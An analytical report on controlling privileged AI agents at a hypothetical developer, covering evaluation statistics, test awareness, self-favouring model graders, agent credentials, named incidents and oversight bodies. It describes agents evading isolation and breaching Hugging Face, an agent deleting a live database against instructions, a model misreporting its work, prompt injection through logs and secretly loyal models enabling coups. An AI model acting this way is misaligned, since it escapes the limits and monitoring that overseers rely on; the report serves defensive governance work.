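| 1,000 | 0.30% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.9 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be zero. But for an action as harmful as copying the model weights, even 0.9 failures a day would be intolerable. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million test runs without a failure. A company can use testing to reject a model that often misbehaves, but it can seldom run enough tests to justify giving an agent sole control of something irreplaceable.

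The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real job. Suppose Tarnside's 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model always fails in some kinds of situation and never in others. The repeats then add nothing, so the company has only 20 useful observations, and the model could still fail in nearly 14% of the situations it will meet. Varying the scenarios is therefore usually more informative than repeating them, although repetition helps when a model's behaviour varies at random. An imperfect grader weakens the result further. If it detects only half of all failures, 1,000 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 500 with a perfect grader.

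Martin and Mercer also warn that people may come to trust a model that is usually right more than one that is obviously unreliable, and so could miss a rare but very damaging falsehood.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of Tarnside's tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the highest plausible failure rate in such situations rises from 0.3% to almost 3%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

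Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the change is for better or worse.

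On the available figures, most of Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5.1 in the weakened sandbox looks real, rather than a result of recognising more tests. Suppose that both models behave perfectly when they recognise a test, and otherwise misbehave equally often. If the share of recognised tests rose from 35% to 43%, the rate of misbehaviour would fall from 21% to about 18%, still far above the 3.1% that Anthropic recorded. However, the recognition rates come from a different set of tests, and a sandbox with an obvious gap may be easier to recognise.

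Tests based on a company's own past work, like OpenAI's simulation, are probably harder for a model to distinguish from real work. They still don't solve the problem, because ordinary work contains few chances to do anything catastrophic. To test realistically whether an agent would steal the weights, developers have to offer it the weights or something that looks like them, and an unusually easy opportunity may look like a test. Mowshowitz thinks evaluations will become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores for a newer model as a sign that developers are falling behind. That may be too pessimistic if the tests also improve, but it is a good reason not to keep the same pass mark for years.

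### Models that choose models

Developers also use AI models to assess other models, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but a model used this way may favour its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models judge news summaries. The models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, this preference became stronger.

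Models show similar favouritism when they screen job applicants. Jiannan Xu, Li and Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that models tended to prefer résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated recruitment, applicants who used the same model as the employer were more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

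A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Developers can test for bias by using questions with checkable answers, or by comparing the model's ratings with those of people who do not know who wrote each answer. Neither study tested a model choosing who should receive privileged control, but a developer has good reason to check for the same problem there.

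More testing can make this kind of bias more likely to decide the result. Suppose that Tarnside's current model scores two possible successors on a 100-point scale and gives three points too many to the one trained on its own outputs. Random error in the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of five points. If the other model is truly two points better, it will still score lower 58% of the time. With 100 times as many questions, the random error shrinks to half a point but the bias remains, so the better model scores lower about 98% of the time. The company might think the result is reliable because it is so consistent.

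If each chosen successor then judges the next, the same preference could persist for several generations. A hidden flaw might also persist, because a grader that shares it may not recognise it as a flaw. Both could happen without the model having any plan or loyalty.

Letting an AI agent choose a reviewer is even more dangerous, because an agent that favours reasoning like its own will tend to pick a reviewer with the same blind spots, whose approval will add little. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. This could help find mistakes, because a person can check each criticism, but Claude's agreement with the assessment should count for much less than an independent reviewer's. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another's outputs.

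Tarnside could bar a grading model from judging any candidate to which it has a tie, as it might bar a manager from assessing a favourite. The company should know which of its own models helped to train which, so these ties are easier to trace than friendships. Other vendors' models may have less obvious ties, because one developer can train a model on another's outputs without permission, a practice that both Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to prevent. Tarnside should therefore test whether a supposedly independent grader favours Tarnside's models, for instance by having it grade answers of known quality without showing which model wrote them. People with no stake in the result could then choose among the graders that pass.

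## How agents' permissions are set and what deployed agents have done with them

Even after a model passes its tests, it cannot restart a training job until someone gives it a credential, a digital pass that other systems accept. Companies have long issued credentials to staff and to ordinary software, but an agent fits neither category well. It acts for a person and chooses many of its own steps, but it is also software that anyone can copy.

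### Borrowed logins, shared keys and separate identities

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's login. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent security, that this has become common. The agent can then reach everything the engineer can, and the logs record its actions under her name. If it deletes a dataset while she is asleep, she will struggle to show that she did not do it. A disloyal engineer can also copy files herself and blame the agent.

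Another shortcut is a shared API key, a long password that lets one program use another. It does not prove who is using it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs where others can find them. If all 200 of Tarnside's training agents used one key, managers could not tell from the logs which agent had altered a run. Revoking the key would also stop all 200 agents, so managers would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

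Long-lived keys make a leak worse. If a company replaces a key once a year and a thief finds it at a random moment, the thief can use it for six months on average. If the key expires after 15 minutes, the average is seven and a half minutes.

The main alternative is to give each agent its own identity. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry group's paper, makes this its first principle and adds that each identity needs its own lifecycle, from creation to removal. But an agent's identity does not determine whose authority it should use. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests asking whether the work belongs to the business as a whole or to a single employee.

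An agent that sorts customers' support tickets does a job for the business, so Thakker would let it run as itself, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes computer systems usually works for one engineer. Thakker would have each of its requests carry her identity as well as its own, and let it do only what both are allowed to do. This is delegation. If *E* is the set of actions open to the engineer, *A* the set open to the agent and *T* the set that the task needs, the agent should be able to perform only the actions in

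*E* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

which means those that appear in all three sets. An engineer at Tarnside may be able to restart any training run and change its settings. If her agent may restart runs but not change settings, and she has asked about run 4417, the overlap is a restart of run 4417 with its existing settings.

### One restart from request to log

Suppose run 4417 stops overnight. One of Tarnside's 40 training operators asks an agent to find out why and restart the run from the last saved copy of the weights. The agent asks a second agent to read the error logs. The table shows how Tarnside could handle this. Its time limits are invented. The scheduler is the program that starts and stops training runs.

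| | Engineer makes the request | First agent takes the task | Second agent reads the logs | Scheduler restarts the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the system identifies | The engineer | The engineer and the first agent | The engineer and both agents | The engineer and the first agent |
| Whose authority applies | Her own, as a training operator | Hers, within the first agent's limits | Hers, within both agents' limits | Hers, with her approval of this restart |
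| What the credential permits | Giving agents work on her runs | Reading the logs of run 4417 and proposing a restart | Reading those logs | One restart with the settings she approved |
| When it expires | At the end of her working day | After 15 minutes | After 5 minutes | On use, or after 10 minutes |
| What the log records | Her sign-in and her request | The task, the agent and its model version | The files it read, and for whom | The proposal, the approval and the result |
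| How to revoke it | Suspend her account | Block the agent's identity and stop the program | Block either agent's identity | Cancel the approval, or stop the run if it has restarted |

The second agent needs to read some logs but has no reason to propose a restart. The first agent should therefore ask Tarnside's authorisation server, the program that issues credentials, for a narrower credential instead of passing on its own, so that permissions shrink at each handover.

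The drawback of letting a helper do only what the agent above it could do is that the first agent must hold every permission that any of its helpers might need. Tarnside could relax the rule and let a specialist agent read logs that the first agent cannot, but the specialist's answer might then reveal the contents of those logs to the first agent.

The scheduler also needs information about the whole chain. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control vendor Permit.io, notes that when one agent calls another, the final service often receives only the second agent's credential. It may not be told who made the original request or what limits she set. Permit.io sells products for this problem, but the point follows from how the credentials work. A log entry that names only the second agent would not help an investigator find the engineer.

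Proposing the restart and carrying it out are separate permissions here, as Thakker recommends for changes to computer systems. The engineer approves a specific run, saved copy and settings. If the agent then changed a setting, the restart would no longer match the approval and the scheduler would reject it. Her approval does not count as two-person approval, because the agent is already using her authority. If the restart changed how the model trains, a second operator should have to approve it too.

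Revoking an agent's credential does not always cut off its access immediately, because some services accept a signed credential without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. The credential keeps working on those services until it expires. Revoking it after the restart would not stop the run either, because the scheduler can continue the run without the agent. Someone investigating a suspicious restart would have to block the agent, stop the run and check any copies of the weights that the run had saved since then.

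### The confused deputy

A program can be led to use its authority for someone who is not entitled to it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, an evaluator at Tarnside who may not restart training runs might ask the agent to restart one. If the agent acts on its own authority alone, the scheduler checks only the agent's permissions and restarts the run. With delegation, the request also identifies the evaluator, so the scheduler rejects it.

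Delegation helps less against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read and the agent follows them. If an error log contained an instruction to restart a different run, the agent's request would carry the engineer's name, and she might well have permission to restart that run. The credential's limit to run 4417 would stop the restart. This is a strong reason to tie credentials to a task as well as to a person, although doing so would not stop a harmful instruction that falls within the task.

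Some companies use a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each outgoing request, so that the agent never sees the credential and cannot leak it. But Thakker warns that a proxy which adds credentials to whatever the agent sends becomes a confused deputy itself. Agents that share one credential behind the proxy also look identical in the logs. He would give the proxy a list of permitted destinations and make it check each agent's identity.

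NIST's later guidance calls for deterministic access decisions, so that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. A company could instead have an AI model use discretion to judge whether each request seems reasonable. This might catch an odd request that no rule anticipated, but a persuasive document could mislead the judging model as well as the agent. It seems safer to let such a model refuse requests that the rules allow, but never grant requests that they forbid.

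### What NIST proposed and what it asked

In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible NIST project to show how existing standards could cover agents. The draft is a concept paper that asks for advice, so it places no duties on anyone. It lists six main standards or groups of standards, most of which would have a part in Tarnside's restart:

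| Standard | What it does | Possible use at Tarnside |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data in a consistent way | Lets the agent find and call the scheduler |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues credentials, called tokens, that carry limited permissions | Gives the agent its 15-minute pass |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who a user is | Signs the engineer in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Identify each agent |
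| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across many systems | Removes a retired agent everywhere |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users and resources | Blocks changes to a run that is under investigation |

These standards can establish which program is running and what it may do, but not whether the model inside it has good aims, so they do not replace tests of the model.

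The project covers agents that a company runs on its own systems, including those that develop and deploy software. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. That scope suits an AI developer's internal agents fairly well, but it would not help a company when someone else's agent unexpectedly accesses its systems.

Booth and colleagues pose several unsettled questions. The hardest may be how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Least privilege depends on someone listing those actions in advance, but a company uses an agent partly because it will find steps that nobody listed. Tarnside could grant broad access at the start, which defeats the purpose of least privilege, or grant little and let the agent ask for more, which sends the company's staff a stream of requests.

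Information can also become sensitive when it is combined. An engineer may be allowed to see the staff rota, the list of training runs and the record of hardware failures. Her agent might read all three and work out when the company's most important run is least protected. Checking her permission for each source would not reveal the problem.

Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent. The system that carries out an agent's actions can record them, but the agent has to report its own intent, and that report could be false even if nobody can alter the log. OpenAI shelved a model in September partly because it did not always describe its work accurately. Investigators should check an agent's stated intent against its recorded actions.

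The other open questions include whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to link its actions to a person's approval. In response to a separate NIST request about securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, wrote that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

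### After the comments closed

The comment period ended on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of its authors. NIST's August post draws on these responses. It warns against shared and long-lived credentials and discusses ways to bind a token to a secret that only its rightful holder has, so that a stolen copy is useless on its own. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

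NIST came closest to answering its own questions on 27 October, when Booth and three co-authors set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. A company should keep an agent's permissions separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and keep a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

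NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate the principles with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with worked examples. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarized the comments and invited further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American federal agencies have had to use for AI since September.) The demonstration was still only planned, so companies setting their agents' permissions today have principles and component standards but no tested design from NIST to copy.

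### Four incidents

The incidents below differ in who granted the access, and that affects what would have prevented them. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies involved.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would separate development databases from live ones. Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction, so the agent could still delete the data if it disobeyed.

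The second case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon blamed user error. It said that misconfigured access controls had given the engineer involved broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said it had begun requiring peer review for access to live systems.

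Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in clearing it of blame. But its explanation is still a criticism of how it set permissions, because an agent that works with an engineer's access inherits any excess. An agent trying several routes to a goal is also more likely to come across that excess than a person, who may go years without using it. Amazon's remedy fits the failure because a second person must now approve a change before it reaches live systems.

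In July 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, using access that nobody had granted them. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents set up an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* repeats these figures from METR's investigation and adds that the agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

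The dates suggest that OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the breach on 16 July. Axios later reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

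Anthropic disclosed its own failures at the end of that July. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and a malicious software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. The models had this access because of the misconfiguration, not because a manager had decided to grant it. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

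| Incident | Access the agent had | Who granted it | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Power to delete a live database | Replit's system, by default | Separate development and live databases |
| Kiro | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Amazon, by its own account through misconfigured controls | Peer review for access to live systems |
| Hugging Face | A test environment, then another company's systems | OpenAI granted the first; nobody granted the second | Training paused, with the largest run held back |
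| Anthropic's evaluations | Real organisations' systems | Nobody; Anthropic had misconfigured the tests | Some evaluations and training environments paused |

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the damage at Replit and Amazon. They would have helped less at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's authorisation server cannot limit a credential that another company issued. In that case the developer has to rely on blocking connections to outside systems and noticing quickly when a block fails. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic listed here are mostly pauses, which give time for repairs but do not show whether the repairs work.

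### Stopping an agent and starting it again

On 16 October three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains them. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. They advise companies to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

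The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If an agent at Tarnside restarted the wrong run because of an instruction hidden in a log, the agencies would not treat that as primarily a control incident. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause. But a company that reported only control incidents could report none while outsiders repeatedly misled its agents, so it should also count the incidents that attackers prompted.

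The agencies say that after an incident, the operator should revoke every credential the agent reached, pause similar agents and investigate whether they were involved. They also want people to check the key facts, along with models from a different family, which may not share the fault. Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the system from copies it has verified and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

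Recovering from an incident during training needs extra care. If Tarnside penalised a model whenever its monitors caught it leaving its test environment, the model might learn to stay inside, or it might learn to leave without triggering the monitors. The agencies therefore advise recovering in a way that does not make later misconduct harder to detect, but they do not claim that anyone has a dependable way to do this.

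Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many tools and services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem in May and suggested containing agents based on their permissions. At Tarnside this would mean keeping a list of every credential each agent holds, so that staff could cancel them all at once. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and on the logs investigators need. Participants warned that failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

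Under the October practices, operators should also notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including those who were not its final target. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for a security company, which stands to gain from alarm about incidents. But the practices are voluntary, and the Hugging Face dates show that an operator may not know there is anyone to notify.

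### Keeping track of thousands of agents

An agent may exist for only seconds, whereas staff join and leave a company slowly enough for its personnel department to keep track. The Biometric Update article on Kantara, an organisation that works on digital identity, describes several resulting risks. Identities can outlive their agents, and someone can exploit a dormant credential. An agent may also become more capable while its permissions stay the same. Replacing the model behind Tarnside's code-reviewing agents could have this effect immediately, which is another reason to test each new model before giving it the old one's access.

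Agents can use too many credentials for a company to rely on cancelling each one. If Tarnside's 400 privileged agents complete 30,000 tasks a day and each task uses three credentials, the company issues 90,000 credentials daily. Even if staff or software fail to cancel only one in a thousand, 90 more credentials stay live each day, or about 33,000 after a year. If every credential expires within an hour, one that isn't cancelled stays live for an hour at most.

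People cannot read all the agents' messages either. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised channel in the Hugging Face case. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them. The developer must therefore use software to choose what people read. The agencies' October practices recommend attacking that software in tests and keeping agents away from it.

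### What a person's approval is worth

Many companies resort to asking a person for approval before an agent does anything important. NIST warns in its August post that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this with an attack on staff logins in which an attacker sends so many sign-in requests that the victim eventually accepts one.

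Anthropic's usage data are consistent with that concern but don't prove it. The company has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve the great majority of requests, and that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some experienced users may have tired of the requests, while others may have learned which tasks are safe and prefer to watch for trouble. Anthropic sells the agent, and people who had problems with it may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

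A high approval rate does not show that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose that 1% of requests are bad. A careful approver refuses 90% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones, so she approves 98.1% of all requests. A colleague who reads nothing and refuses 2% at random approves 98%. Their approval rates are almost identical, but out of 40 bad requests she would approve about four and he about 39.

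Tarnside could tell the two approvers apart by planting 20 bad requests among the real ones. On average, the careful approver would let about two through, and her colleague would let through nearly all of them. The number of planted requests caught would measure human oversight far better than the number of requests people have approved, which is the figure a company is likely to have.

Workload also affects how well approval works. If each of Tarnside's 200 training agents asks for approval 20 times a day, the 40 training operators receive an average of 100 requests each. At one minute per request, reviewing them would take an operator an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many would switch approval off if they could, and those who kept it on would probably read less and less.

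It would be better for fixed rules to settle routine requests and for people to decide only on the few actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. If only one request in 200 needed a person, the operators would receive 20 a day in total, and each would see one every other day. They would have time to examine it and would not expect it to be routine. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a series of actions in advance. These reduce interruptions, but they are better suited to predictable work, such as restarting a run with the same settings, than to an open-ended investigation.

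Individual users should not be able to switch off approval for those few actions. An engineer who automatically approves edits to her own test code risks mainly her own time, and she can usually undo the damage. In that case, she can reasonably watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each edit. That is not enough when the agent can copy the model weights or change a live safety filter, because the harm may be complete before anyone reacts.

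## Who appoints and checks the people in control

If Tarnside's chief executive appoints all five release approvers, she can fill the posts with allies without breaking any approval rule. Someone whose job does not depend on her therefore has to check her, and someone has to appoint that checker.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, the plotter would no longer need their cooperation.

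A plot is more likely to meet a refusal if it needs more people. If it needs *n* people and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 5%, that chance is 0.6% for 100 people, 36% for 20 and 77% for five. Needing fewer people still helps the plotter in practice, although one refusal may encourage others and a careful plotter will recruit the people least likely to refuse.

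Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A few senior people could keep sole access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion or planning, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. The leaders of an AI company could build models that are secretly loyal to them.

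A secretly loyal model would behave normally for everyone else and help whoever it was loyal to when an opportunity came. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Ordinary testing might well miss such a loyalty. If the model reveals it in only one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of including such a situation. Checking who changed the training data, and why, may work better than testing the finished model.

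They want developers to adopt rules against using AI for coups and enforce them on their own leaders. They also want auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems. They want governments to set principles for official use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Having several suppliers has the same advantage as having approvers with unrelated errors, because a plotter would have to corrupt each of them.

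This danger depends on AI that can replace most of the people a state relies on, and a plotter would also need agents more reliable than the model that OpenAI shelved in September. Both requirements suggest that the danger is not immediate. Waiting to set new limits on a company's leaders is still risky, because the company is unlikely to accept them after its leaders have gained that much power.

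The safeguards can also create problems. Giving more parties access to a powerful model makes a monopoly on it less likely, but creates more opportunities for theft and careless use. A rule against helping with coups requires someone to decide which orders are legitimate, and in a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be the lawful government. A model that refuses orders too readily could obstruct an elected leader.

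Online readers of *AI-enabled coups* also disagreed about how the danger relates to AI systems seizing power for themselves. One commenter thought a human takeover would mainly reduce the chance of no takeover, rather than reducing that chance and the chance of an AI takeover equally, because a plotter who relies on AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. If that is right, limiting what a company's leaders can do alone also protects against misaligned models.

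### A committee and a trust

The committee that oversees releases at OpenAI originally included Sam Altman, the chief executive and the person it most needed to check. The company's board formed this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

After that review, Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer.

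Descriptions of the committee's power vary. The 2024 update gave it authority to delay a release "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether it could stop a release that the rest of the board supported. OpenAI (2025) stated the authority without that phrase. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

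The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Removing Altman from the committee stopped him from judging his own releases, but he still sat on the Foundation's board when the present structure took effect in October 2025.

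In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A chief executive who wanted a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose someone who says this in public. Christiano also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify, but the committee itself had given them little to verify. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined.

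Formal power to dismiss an executive can also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. This complicates the argument about coups, because the staff protected the chief executive from his overseers by threatening to withhold their labour. If agents did most of the work, a board could dismiss an executive without fearing a walkout, but an executive who controlled the agents could also ignore the staff.

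Anthropic uses a different design, described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of its shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed the number of these directors to grow to a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

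The trust has already had to replace people. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, another of the original five, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His later move to OpenAI's committee illustrates how few people have the expertise for these posts. This scarcity makes ties between the companies and the people who check them more likely, even when everyone behaves well.

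| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | OpenAI's board | Anthropic's board |
| Who fills vacancies | The Foundation's board | The remaining trustees |
| What it can do | Delay a release | Elect and remove directors |
| Who could weaken it | The Foundation's board, which has made governance commitments to two state attorneys general | A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders |

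Letting trustees choose their successors keeps the choice away from the chief executive, but a group that picks its own members can become uniform, and no outsider can correct it. The one-year term is also a weakness, because a trustee who annoys the others could lose the post within months. The stockholders' power is meant as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, and the majority they need to use it rises as the trust gains power. But the trust exists to counterbalance the stockholders' own financial interest in releases.

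The two bodies suit different problems, so a developer could reasonably have both. OpenAI's committee can stop a dangerous release immediately, but only if managers tell it about the danger. Anthropic's trust works more slowly, by changing who supervises the managers, but it does not depend on hearing about each release in time.

### Outsiders invited inside

Part-time directors learn most of what they know about the company from its managers. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. In November OpenAI named four organisations for its first phase. Both promises are voluntary, so neither company has to admit an evaluator it dislikes or invite one back.

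An evaluator that accepts no fee still needs access from developers. If its reputation rests on seeing unreleased models, it has reason to avoid offending the companies that show them. METR's assessment of four developers' internal agents depended on such access. A developer would reduce this pressure by promising to publish the evaluator's conclusions whatever they are and to give it access for a fixed period.

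The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House at the end of September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It too is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If a signatory can choose the auditor, set the auditor's fee and appoint the committee that receives the audit report, the same executives may influence all three decisions.

State rules can take some of these choices away from the company. Illinois requires developers to have an audit, and California's auditor registry covers who is fit to carry one out. Neither rule guarantees that the auditor is independent if the developer can still choose and pay an auditor from the list.

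If a registry lists six competent audit firms and one is lenient, a developer that wants an easy audit will hire that one every time. A lottery would assign the developer the lenient firm one time in six. The other five firms would also have less reason to become lenient, because leniency would no longer win them work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required factory audits by approved auditors, but the audits were still very unreliable. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's water and air, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

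The scheme had several protections against cheating. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

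Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They chose 233 of them at random for the new system, which worked as follows:

1. A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
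2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

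The other 240 factories kept the old system. The researchers also had the same colleges make surprise visits to some of these factories, to compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. Six months after the final audits, the researchers measured pollution across the whole sample.

| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80% |
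| Auditors' readings compared with repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | Nearly 70% of the gap closed |
| Factories' actual pollution | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Water pollution alone | | 0.30 standard deviations lower |
| Air pollution alone | | 0.05 standard deviations lower, which could be chance |

The effect on reporting was large. Under the old system, suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

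The fall in pollution is less certain, because it depends heavily on a few very dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall fall shrank from 0.21 standard deviations to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could also be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the result as a 28% fall in emissions.

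The dirtiest factories improved most, which makes sense because truthful reports about them were the most likely to lead to serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully at the factories where the lottery had placed them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Xu's colonial governors similarly performed worse in the same post while they had a tie to the minister. In both cases, people's relationship to whoever controlled their rewards affected how they behaved.

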